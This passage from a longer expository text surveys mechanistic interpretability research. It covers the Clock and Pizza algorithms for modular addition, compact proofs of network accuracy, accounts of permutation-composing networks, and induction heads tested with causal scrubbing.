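The constant-attention network also needed several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got every pair with certain values of a − b wrong. Its three main circles together reached 99.7%. It also had three extra circles, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on a main circle became neighbours, just as 5 and 2 do at frequency 2. By the end of training, these extra circles added only the last 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they form early to compensate for the Pizza's weakness and that weight decay later shrinks them.

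### Telling the two apart

The Clock's score for the right answer should be the same for all pairs with the same sum, while the Pizza's should vary. For example, with a modulus of 7 and frequencies 1 and 2, the pairs 3 + 4, 2 + 5 and 1 + 6 all give 0. The Clock gives the right answer a total score of 2.00 for each pair, while the Pizza gives it 1.52, 1.12 and 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance. They calculated how much the right answer's logit varied among pairs with the same a − b. They averaged this over all values of a − b and divided by the variation across all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the distance between the two numbers determines the network's confidence, and higher if it doesn't. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

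A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of small changes to the two input vectors. The Pizza adds the vectors, so a small change to either has the same effect on the logits. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing a's vector depends on b. The average similarity between the two effects was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. This is weaker evidence than the logit pattern, because constant attention adds the two vectors almost by design.

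Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas directly. They isolated each of the constant-attention network's three main circles and tried to predict all 205,379 logits with each formula. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%. The formulas differ by only one factor, so the Clock formula would score about 80% even on a network that implemented the Pizza algorithm perfectly. A formula can therefore fit well and still describe the wrong algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' formula scored much higher on their own network, at 95%, but a high score is more convincing when researchers have also tested a rival formula.

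### Moving from one algorithm to the other

To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues built networks that lie between the two designs. If M is the table of a head's attention weights and J is a table of the same size filled with ones, they replaced M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

They call α the attention rate. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 every weight is 1.

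Networks of width 128 learned the Pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the linear layers becoming more capable as the network widens, while each attention weight remains a single number.

If so, a wide enough network might use the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. After several tries at a width of 1,024, they found a network that did, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. Since its attention weights were free to vary, the network's design alone can't explain the symmetry.

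Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks use both algorithms, running the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. One network with ordinary attention also showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, which gradually faded.

Zhong and colleagues' map of the two algorithms also leaves out most of the networks they trained. It includes only those whose embeddings formed clean circles, 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Plots of the others showed lines or looping curves, which they left for later study.

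### A remainder theorem behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 15 = 3 × 5. It guarantees that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14. To add 8 and 11 with a modulus of 15, one can therefore work with remainders alone:

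- Divided by 3, both numbers leave 2. The remainders add up to 4, which leaves 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13.
- Divided by 5, the numbers leave 3 and 1. The remainders add up to 4, so the answer is 4, 9 or 14.

Only 4 is on both lists, and 8 + 11 = 19 does leave 4 when divided by 15.

Waves can be used to group numbers in the same way. With a modulus of 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three steps, so it has the same value at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. Mathematicians call such a group a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, so no wave divides the numbers into exact groups like these.

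McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets as groups of numbers that sit close together on a circle. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other, so 42, 50, 58 and 66 form an approximate coset. A neuron that responds strongly to 50 will also respond to the others. Each frequency picks out a different group around the right answer, and adding up the scores favours the number that belongs to all the groups.

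McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random and equally strong, a network with slightly more frequencies than the natural logarithm of the modulus should have an even chance of scoring the right answer comfortably above every wrong one. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies for a modulus of 113, whose natural logarithm is 4.7. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

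Their other main evidence comes from replacing neurons with fitted waves. They fitted each first-layer neuron's input with a wave in a plus a wave in b, and networks with these replacements still got every sum right across a wide range of training settings. In transformers with more than one MLP layer, the later layers also needed waves in a + b.

### How far the evidence supports the unification

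These experiments are good evidence that the networks add with waves at a few frequencies, but much weaker evidence that they use the remainder theorem. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons respond on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that this is true of any wave. Since the Clock and the Pizza both use waves, the result would hold whether or not they were the same algorithm.

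A more demanding test is whether networks favor frequencies that give exact cosets when the modulus has factors. With a modulus of 66, the networks did, and McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence that networks tend to follow the remainder theorem. With a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13, they found no such tendency in 100,000 training runs. They count this as support too, because it suggests that networks use exact and approximate cosets alike. The test can't do much to confirm the theory if both outcomes count as support.

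The comparison with the theorem is also loose. In the example with 15, neither remainder identifies the answer on its own. With a prime modulus, every number has its own position on every circle, so one frequency is enough in principle, as when frequency 1 alone gave the right answer to 3 + 5. Further frequencies widen the right answer's margin over the others, whereas the second remainder is needed to rule out wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues accept that single-frequency solutions are possible but say that networks rarely learn them.

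McCracken and colleagues don't deny that the Clock and the Pizza can use very different circuits. They compare the two to versions of one search method that store their data differently. They also draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it uses and the physical parts that carry out those steps. They place their own account at the level of the problem, while Zhong and colleagues' distinction concerns the steps, so both could be right.

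### Whether the Clock exists

Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and plotted the values that reach them before ReLU for every pair of inputs. In both networks the pairs formed a disc, as midpoints do, rather than the circle they would form if attention had already added the angles. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

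Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks for each of four designs. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were equal or nearly equal. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This conclusion applies to a Clock that finishes multiplying in the attention layer. Nanda and colleagues thought attention did only part of the multiplication and the MLP layer did the rest, which is compatible with a disc at the MLP's input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also contrast their simple waves with the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the neurons. But Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs after ReLU, and applying ReLU to a sum of two waves can create products.

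Some differences between the two kinds of transformer also remain. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' measurements, the two kinds overlapped, but gradient symmetricity still separated many of the networks. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention received a wave in a + b, which means attention had done some multiplying. They conclude in an appendix that both kinds are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that both add vectors to form a disc. The evidence fits a range of networks better than two separate kinds or a single one.

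### When two algorithms count as the same

Part of this dispute is about what "the same algorithm" means. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures the everyday idea, partly because people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), describes two simple rules, one too loose and the other too strict. The first counts two programs as the same algorithm whenever they give the same answers, which makes a fast method the same as an exhaustive search. The second requires identical code, so adding a comment creates a new algorithm.

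If two networks counted as running the same algorithm whenever they gave the same answers, the Clock and the Pizza would be the same algorithm for modular addition, but so would a table of all 3,481 answers, and there would be no difference between computing and lookup. If the networks also needed identical weights, almost every training run would count as a new algorithm. A useful comparison has to lie somewhere between these extremes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise makes the comparison of two networks depend on a chosen level of abstraction.

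A coarse description of the algorithms is enough to decide whether these networks compute their answers. Both kinds of network combine the positions of two numbers into a new quantity and use it to score every candidate answer, even for pairs that weren't in the training data. Nobody in the dispute suggests that either kind looks up the answer to each pair. The claim that the networks compute their answers still stands, even though they don't all use the rotation algorithm, as had been claimed.

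The finer level still helps predict how a network behaves. Someone who knew only that the constant-attention network adds with waves would not expect its confidence to drop when two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles.

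## Explanations turned into proofs of accuracy

The checks described so far mostly measure how well an explanation fits a network on average, and a wrong explanation can still score fairly well. The Clock formula, for example, accounted for 75% of the variance in a Pizza network's logits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter check. They use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain number, and the proof has to take less computation than running the network on every input.

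### How an explanation becomes a guarantee

A compact proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is the same for every network of a given design, so the length of the proof depends mainly on how many operations the program performs.

A program that always returns 0 gives a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy, but not a useful one. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works, but it takes the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by how high the bound is and its simplicity by how short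 the proof is, and notes that improving one tends to worsen the other.

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a logit 5 higher than every other answer's, and the unexplained part can change any logit by at most 2. At worst, the unexplained part lowers the right answer's logit by 2 and raises a wrong answer's by 2. The right answer still leads by 1, so the input counts as correct. If the unexplained part could change each logit by 3, the right answer might fall behind by 1, and the input would count as wrong even if the network gets it right.

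Gross and colleagues describe this as ablation with the most damaging values possible, instead of the average used in ordinary ablation. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the argument has to hold whatever explanation the program uses. It only lowers the bound by leaving more of the network unexplained.

A proof that a network is accurate is better evidence that it computes its answers if the proof takes less work than checking every input. A guarantee of accuracy alone doesn't show this, since a lookup table can also be proved accurate by checking every entry. If the table's entries are unrelated, checking some of them gives no information about the rest, so a proof has to check them all. A proof that covers many inputs at once has to use something those inputs have in common inside the network.

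### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer, and a residual stream 32 numbers wide. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network has only about 8,300 weights for about 16.8 million possible inputs, so it can't be storing a separate answer for each input.

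At the last position, the head attends far more to larger numbers than to smaller ones and copies what it attends to. Each step up in size raises a number's attention score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 9, 5, these averages put about 90% of the attention on 12, about 8% on 10 and about 2% on 9. The head therefore mostly copies 12, which gets the highest logit.

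The weights fit this description closely. When Gross and colleagues split the table of attention scores into simple patterns, the pattern that follows the size of the number was about 620 times stronger than the next. Accuracy didn't fall when they removed the part of the scores that depends on position. The model reliably copies only numbers that are about 7 or higher, but all four numbers are smaller than that in just 0.01% or so of inputs.

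They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the range:

| Proof | Cases it goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | every input | about 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | sets of three numbers | about 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | pairs of numbers | about 2^21 | 0.70 |

The cubic proof relies on the head outputting a weighted average of what it copies. In the input 10, 12, 9, 5, the last number is 5, and both 10 and 9 could pull the output away from 12. If the network is right when only 10 interferes, and also when only 9 does, then it is right when both do. So it is enough to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Since position hardly matters, the proof also assumes the least favourable order.

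The sub-cubic proofs can't check every set of three numbers. Instead, they use the finding that numbers well below the largest get very little attention. They group these numbers together and assume that the most damaging one is present.

The guaranteed accuracy of 0.70 is far below the true accuracy, but proving it takes only about two million operations for 16.8 million inputs, or about one operation for every eight inputs. Just reading the entries in a table of unrelated answers to those inputs would take more operations.

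The bound also depends on how a proof combines the worst cases of different parts. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even. A second part adds between −7 and −5 when the number is odd, and between 2 and 4 when it is even. The smallest possible lead is 2, when the number is even. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately adds 0 and −7 and gets −7, although the two can't happen together. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second part's average effect, here −6 or 3, into the first part. The first part then adds 4 or 3, the second adds at least −1, and the bound is 3 − 1 = 2. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 0.70 to 0.35.

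Some of the proofs that require less computation replace the attention scores with the size pattern alone. The closer a network's scores were to that pattern, the higher its bound tended to be, even among proofs of the same length. This supports using the bound to grade an explanation, although the clearest of these trends accounted for only 41% of the variance in the bounds.

### Small errors that compound

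Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle to shorter proofs as "compounding structureless error." The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, which are tables of weights. Each matrix consists of a simple pattern and a small remainder that looks like noise. In the trained networks, these remainders have little effect on the product. But a proof can't assume this, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error in the scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound useless.

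Likewise, in a simple sum, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but they could add up to 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless there is a reason to rule it out. Gross and colleagues could find the true error by multiplying out the matrices, but the proof was supposed to avoid that work.

They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a network don't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple algorithm quite closely without anyone being able to prove much about it. One option they suggest is to settle for estimates that hold in typical cases instead of guarantees for the worst case.

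### The Pizza's MLP layer as the area under a curve

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer, and ReLU makes MLP layers harder to simplify. *Modular addition without black-boxes* derives from the weights how the MLP layer in constant-attention Pizza networks doubles a midpoint's angle.

As before, let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle. The midpoint of a and b lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and apart from its scale its output is

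ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)),

where φ, the input phase, sets where the neuron's wave starts. The neuron adds this output to the logit for each candidate c, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is therefore twice the input phase. In the main network this relation held almost exactly, and the neurons' phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

Adding up the neurons' contributions is then like estimating the area under a curve by filling it with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, the product of the two expressions gives the height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives the width. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be the exact area:

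∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The half angle has become the full angle of the sum.

A fairly small number of neurons comes close to the exact area. If a + b and c are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons of equal width give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693.

The paper turns this into a guarantee by using the fact that the curve's slope is never steeper than 2. The curve therefore can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle, which limits the error. The limit is the same for every a, b and c, so a single calculation covers all inputs, and its length grows only with the number of neurons. After allowing for output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases, the proved limits for the main network's four frequencies were 48% to 70% of the average size of the exact result. The actual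 error, measured by running every input, was 3% to 5%.

The proved limit is so much higher because it ignores cancellation between rectangles that overshoot and neighbours that undershoot. Even so, a limit below 100% shows that the integral captures part of what the layer does. This guarantee covers only one step of the calculation, not the accuracy of the whole network. The explanation also fit some networks better than others. Of 151 networks, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron, and the paper calculated limits only for those.

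The same analysis explains an odd result. Across all the logits of the main network, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula for only 86%, although the network's attention was constant. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term to the logits proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The term raises the right answer's score most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. In the earlier example, 5 + 2 modulo 7, the Pizza's factor at frequency 1 was only 0.22, while −cos(w(a − b)) is 0.90. When a and b are close together, the term is negative and lowers an already high score. The network's confidence therefore depends less on the distance between the numbers, which makes it more like a Clock.

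### Two accounts of networks that compose permutations

A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and carrying out two permutations one after the other gives a third. Suppose four cards are in the order 1 2 3 4. Swapping the first and third cards gives 3 2 1 4, and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing the row first and then swapping the first and third cards gives 2 3 4 1, so the order of the two steps matters, unlike in addition.

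In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations and 14,400 ordered pairs. Their account uses representation theory, which replaces each permutation with a matrix so that combining permutations becomes multiplying matrices. With two cards, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves them in place, and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps them. Multiplying the second matrix by itself gives the first, just as swapping two cards twice puts them back.

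Adding up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal gives its trace. For matrices like these, the trace is the number of cards that stay in place, so it is highest when nothing moves. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm uses this to find the answer:

1. The embedding turns the two input permutations into matrices.
2. The hidden layer multiplies the matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined permutation.
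3. For each candidate answer, the output weights combine this matrix with the matrix that undoes the candidate, and the trace becomes the logit. For the right answer everything cancels, nothing moves, and the trace is highest.

The rotation algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrix entries are the cosines and sines of the angles. In the main permutation network, the traces from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the logits, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70%. They also reported finding the product matrices in the hidden layer, but didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

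In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task with the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. Of the 24 ways to order four cards, six leave card 4 in fourth place. These six form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another of the six. Combining each of them with a swap of the first and fourth places gives the six orders that have card 4 in first place. These orders form a coset of the subgroup, like the sets of numbers with the same remainder in the example with 15. The researchers found that the input a neuron received from each permutation usually took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

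On their account, the neurons check where single cards end up. Card 1 finishes fifth only if the first shuffle puts it in the place that the second shuffle moves to fifth. In one of Stander and colleagues' examples, a neuron gives the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so the sum is zero only if the two places match. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed have to detect those. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of a card and a final place identify the answer.

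Stander and colleagues tested this by changing 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of the values from one permutation reduced accuracy to 0%, because matching places no longer cancelled. Reversing the signs for both permutations left accuracy at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which also detects negative sums, lowered the loss from about 2 × 10^−6 to 4 × 10^−13. They argued that the representation account doesn't predict this improvement. They also found no evidence of the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps.

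### The structure both accounts missed

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied the same networks and found that each earlier account had described part of a larger structure.

If three objects stand for the corners of an equilateral triangle, their six permutations are the rotations and reflections that fit the triangle back onto itself. Each of these is a 2 × 2 matrix. Together the matrices form a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and the permutations that move one corner to a given place form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had said. For five objects, the most common shape has five corners in four dimensions.

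A circuit of this kind has at least one neuron for every pair of corners b and b′. For input permutations x and y, its score for a candidate answer z is

−Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′).

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, a is a fixed direction shared by all the neurons, and the sum runs over all pairs of corners. The dot is the dot product, which attention also uses to combine a query and a key.

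Changing the input permutations moves the corners around, so the neurons exchange roles, but the set of pairs stays the same. A candidate's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the right answer. In the triangle, suppose the corners are 1 unit from the centre and have the values 1, 0 and −1 along the direction a. The right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1. The same six scores appear for all 36 input pairs, attached to different candidates, so if the circuit is right for one pair, it is right for all of them.

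Wu and colleagues used this symmetry to write a compact proof. From each trained network, their program builds an ideal network that follows the formula exactly. It needs to run the ideal network only once to find the margin between the right answer's logit and the next highest. It then calculates the most that the logits of the real and ideal networks can differ, and counts an input pair as correct if the margin is larger than that difference.

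The researchers trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. For about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these broke the pattern, either because the neurons didn't share one direction or because some pairs of corners were missing. Among the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

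Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. Their proof based on cosets gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The coset explanation establishes that a neuron's input takes one value per coset, but not which values it takes or how the output weights use them, so the proof has to cover the worst case for both.

The shape also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that, of two four-dimensional representations, their networks learned one much more often than the other. The smallest shape for the more common one has 5 corners and needs 25 neurons, compared with 10 corners and 100 neurons for the rarer one.

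All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined show the coset pattern, so the coset account isn't simply false. Wu and colleagues treat a high bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a low one as only weak evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. Interventions have the opposite weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account couldn't fit, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The coset account could have failed these interventions, which would have counted against it, but the fact that it passed was only weak support.

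### Guarantees for larger networks

Several papers from 2026 extend provable guarantees to other networks. Most of them prove that an explanation still holds when an input changes slightly, rather than proving accuracy over all inputs as earlier work did.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's throughout a small region around each input. They worked with small image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits and traffic signs. When they searched in the usual way, by testing sample inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits met this standard, depending on the dataset. When they required a proof at each step of the search, all the circuits met it and were only slightly larger. This search took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second without proofs.

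*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to attention heads in language models, including GPT-2 small (124 million weights). Earlier researchers had identified two of GPT-2 small's first-layer heads as attending to a previous copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and checked whether each head would keep the same main target if the input vectors changed slightly. At the smallest change they tested, they could certify this for one head in all 60 sentences and for the other in only one, so two heads with the same label can differ greatly in stability. The changes were at most a few percent of what it takes to turn one token into another, so the result doesn't cover sentences with different words.

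Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. It certified only 41.1% of the second-layer attention targets it checked, although attacks failed to shift 90.9% of them. Beyond the first layer, the calculation includes an error term that they estimate from samples and enlarge by a safety factor, so the result is weaker than a full proof.

Many explanations of language models rely on a replacement network, a second network trained to imitate part of the model using features people can interpret. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated limits on how far such replacements can depart from GPT-2 and several other open models when synonyms replace words in the input. The limits covered one layer at a time, because the method can't yet handle a whole model. In GPT-2, the replacements became less faithful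 in later layers. Ladner and Althoff also found inputs on which the actual mismatch was larger in those layers, so loose proofs don't fully explain the decline. Training a replacement for one layer with the proof in mind cut the proved limit by about 90%.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) stays closest to the original aim of proving how well a model performs. It describes how to build a compact proof automatically from a crosscoder, a network that describes several layers of a model with one shared set of features. The test model has 33 million weights and writes simple children's stories. The proof gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the full model. At each layer, it multiplies the error bound from the previous layers by the most that the layer could amplify an error, then adds the layer's own error. If every layer could triple an error and added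 0.1 of its own, the bound would grow from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

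## Induction heads: copying what came next last time

The networks that add numbers or combine permutations each learned only one artificial task. Induction heads form in models that learn to predict ordinary text, so they are a more direct test of the claim that language models only look answers up. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the logit of "Okafor". This is a kind of retrieval, so it is harder to use as a counterexample to that claim.

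Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered induction heads while reverse-engineering small language models that had attention layers but no MLP layers (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

### What a single attention layer does

Elhage and colleagues found that models with one attention layer work mostly as lookup tables. Each head stores associations between an earlier token, the current token and the next one. For example, if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", a head might raise the logit of "mind". The head splits these associations between two tables. One records how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the other records how much each attended token raises the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which the head's weights store in compressed form.

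The split causes predictable mistakes. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the second table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay" whatever the current token is. Many of these heads also copy earlier tokens, but only to places where the stored statistics make the copied token plausible.

### The two steps

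An induction head needs a second layer. Take five tokens picked at random, except that the last repeats the first:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | moss | kettle | orbit | seven | moss |
| Mark left by the first head | none | moss | kettle | orbit | seven |

At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and stores a mark that identifies it. At position 5, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, "moss". The query matches the mark stored at position 2, so the head attends there and copies that position's token, "kettle". If "kettle" comes next, the same steps then lead to "orbit".

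One layer isn't enough because a head's attention score depends only on what the two positions contain. Before the first head runs, nothing at position 2 indicates that "moss" came before it.

The steps don't depend on which tokens are involved, so they should also work on nonsense. There are about 10^235 possible sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a randomly chosen one almost certainly doesn't appear in the training text. Elhage and colleagues repeated a random sequence three times and found that the induction heads attended to the right places in the repeats.

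### Matching and copying as matrices

Each head does two separate things. A matrix W_QK, which combines the query and key weights, determines where it attends. Another matrix, W_OV, combines the value and output weights and determines what it adds to the residual stream. If x_i is the vector at the current position and x_j the vector at an earlier one, then

attention score = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j
output if the head attends only to j = W_OV x_j.

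By the second layer, x_j contains the embedding of its own token, e_j, and the mark, P e_(j−1), where P is the first head's W_OV matrix. The part of the score that matters for induction is

e_iᵀ W_QK P e_(j−1).

An induction head scores each earlier position by comparing the current token with the token just before that position. Calculating this score for every pair of tokens gives a matching table. For the head to find repeats, the large entries must be on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. To copy, the head also needs a second table with large entries on the diagonal, so that attending to a token raises that token's logit.

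Suppose every diagonal entry in the matching table is 5 and every other entry is 0. In the example, position 2 scores 5 and the other four positions score 0. Softmax then gives position 2 a weight of e^5/(e^5 + 4), or about 97%. A table with the same number all along its diagonal contains no information about which words tend to go together, whereas the one-layer tables contain only that information.

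The tables in real models are much less tidy, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. In a copying table, a positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but both tables of every induction head in the model had mostly positive ones.

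Elhage and colleagues note that this measure isn't conclusive. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet its first diagonal entry is negative, so the first token would lower its own logit. They also corrected a diagram of how the heads connect, which a software bug had made too simple. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, rather than just the previous one.

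Other models produce the same behaviour differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a mechanism in GPT-2 that uses positions. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, gave the most complete account of the weights, though for an artificial task. Their model read a list of items and labels and had to give the label of one item when it appeared again. It had two attention layers with one head each, and its weight tables were close to clean diagonals. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the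 model is. Only three of these became large, and they correspond to attending to the previous item, matching it and copying the label. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only those three to change, the induction head formed slightly faster. They also proved that, in this reduced model, the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

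### A stricter test of the textbook account

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the two-step account with a method called causal scrubbing. Researchers first state a hypothesis about which information each part of a network uses. They then replace that part's other inputs with values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is correct, the replacements should not make the network's predictions worse.

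The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Redwood tested it on ordinary web text, at tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

The textbook account makes three claims about an induction head: its query comes only from the current token, its keys come only from the previous-token head, and the values it copies come only from the tokens themselves. Tested one at a time, these recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap. Tested together, they recovered only 35%, which leaves the loss at about 0.194. The researchers then refined the account:

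| Hypothesis | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbook account | 35% |
| Also include the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also match on the last three tokens instead of one | 76% |
| Also allow for three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
| Also allow for unusual behaviour of the previous-token head near quotation marks and a few common words | 89% |

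The first refinement helps because first-layer heads often attend to the current token itself and change its vector in a regular way, and the induction heads have learned to use the changed vector. The second refinement helps because a longer match is better evidence that a phrase is repeating. If a tokenizer splits a surname into three pieces, matching the first two predicts the third more reliably than matching the second alone.

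The score of 35% shows that an account can be very incomplete even when the weights seem to support it. But these hypotheses only specify which information the heads use, not whether they compare tokens for sameness, so even a score of 100% wouldn't have established that they do. The evidence for the matching rule comes from the weights and the random sequences, and none of the refinements replaces that rule with stored pairs of words.

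### Evidence from small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed, more broadly, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and studied 34 models with up to 13 billion weights.

Large models have many layers and MLPs, which makes their weights much harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

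In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the difference in loss between early and late tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means the right token became about 1.5 times as probable late in the text as early on. The change made a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little from context.

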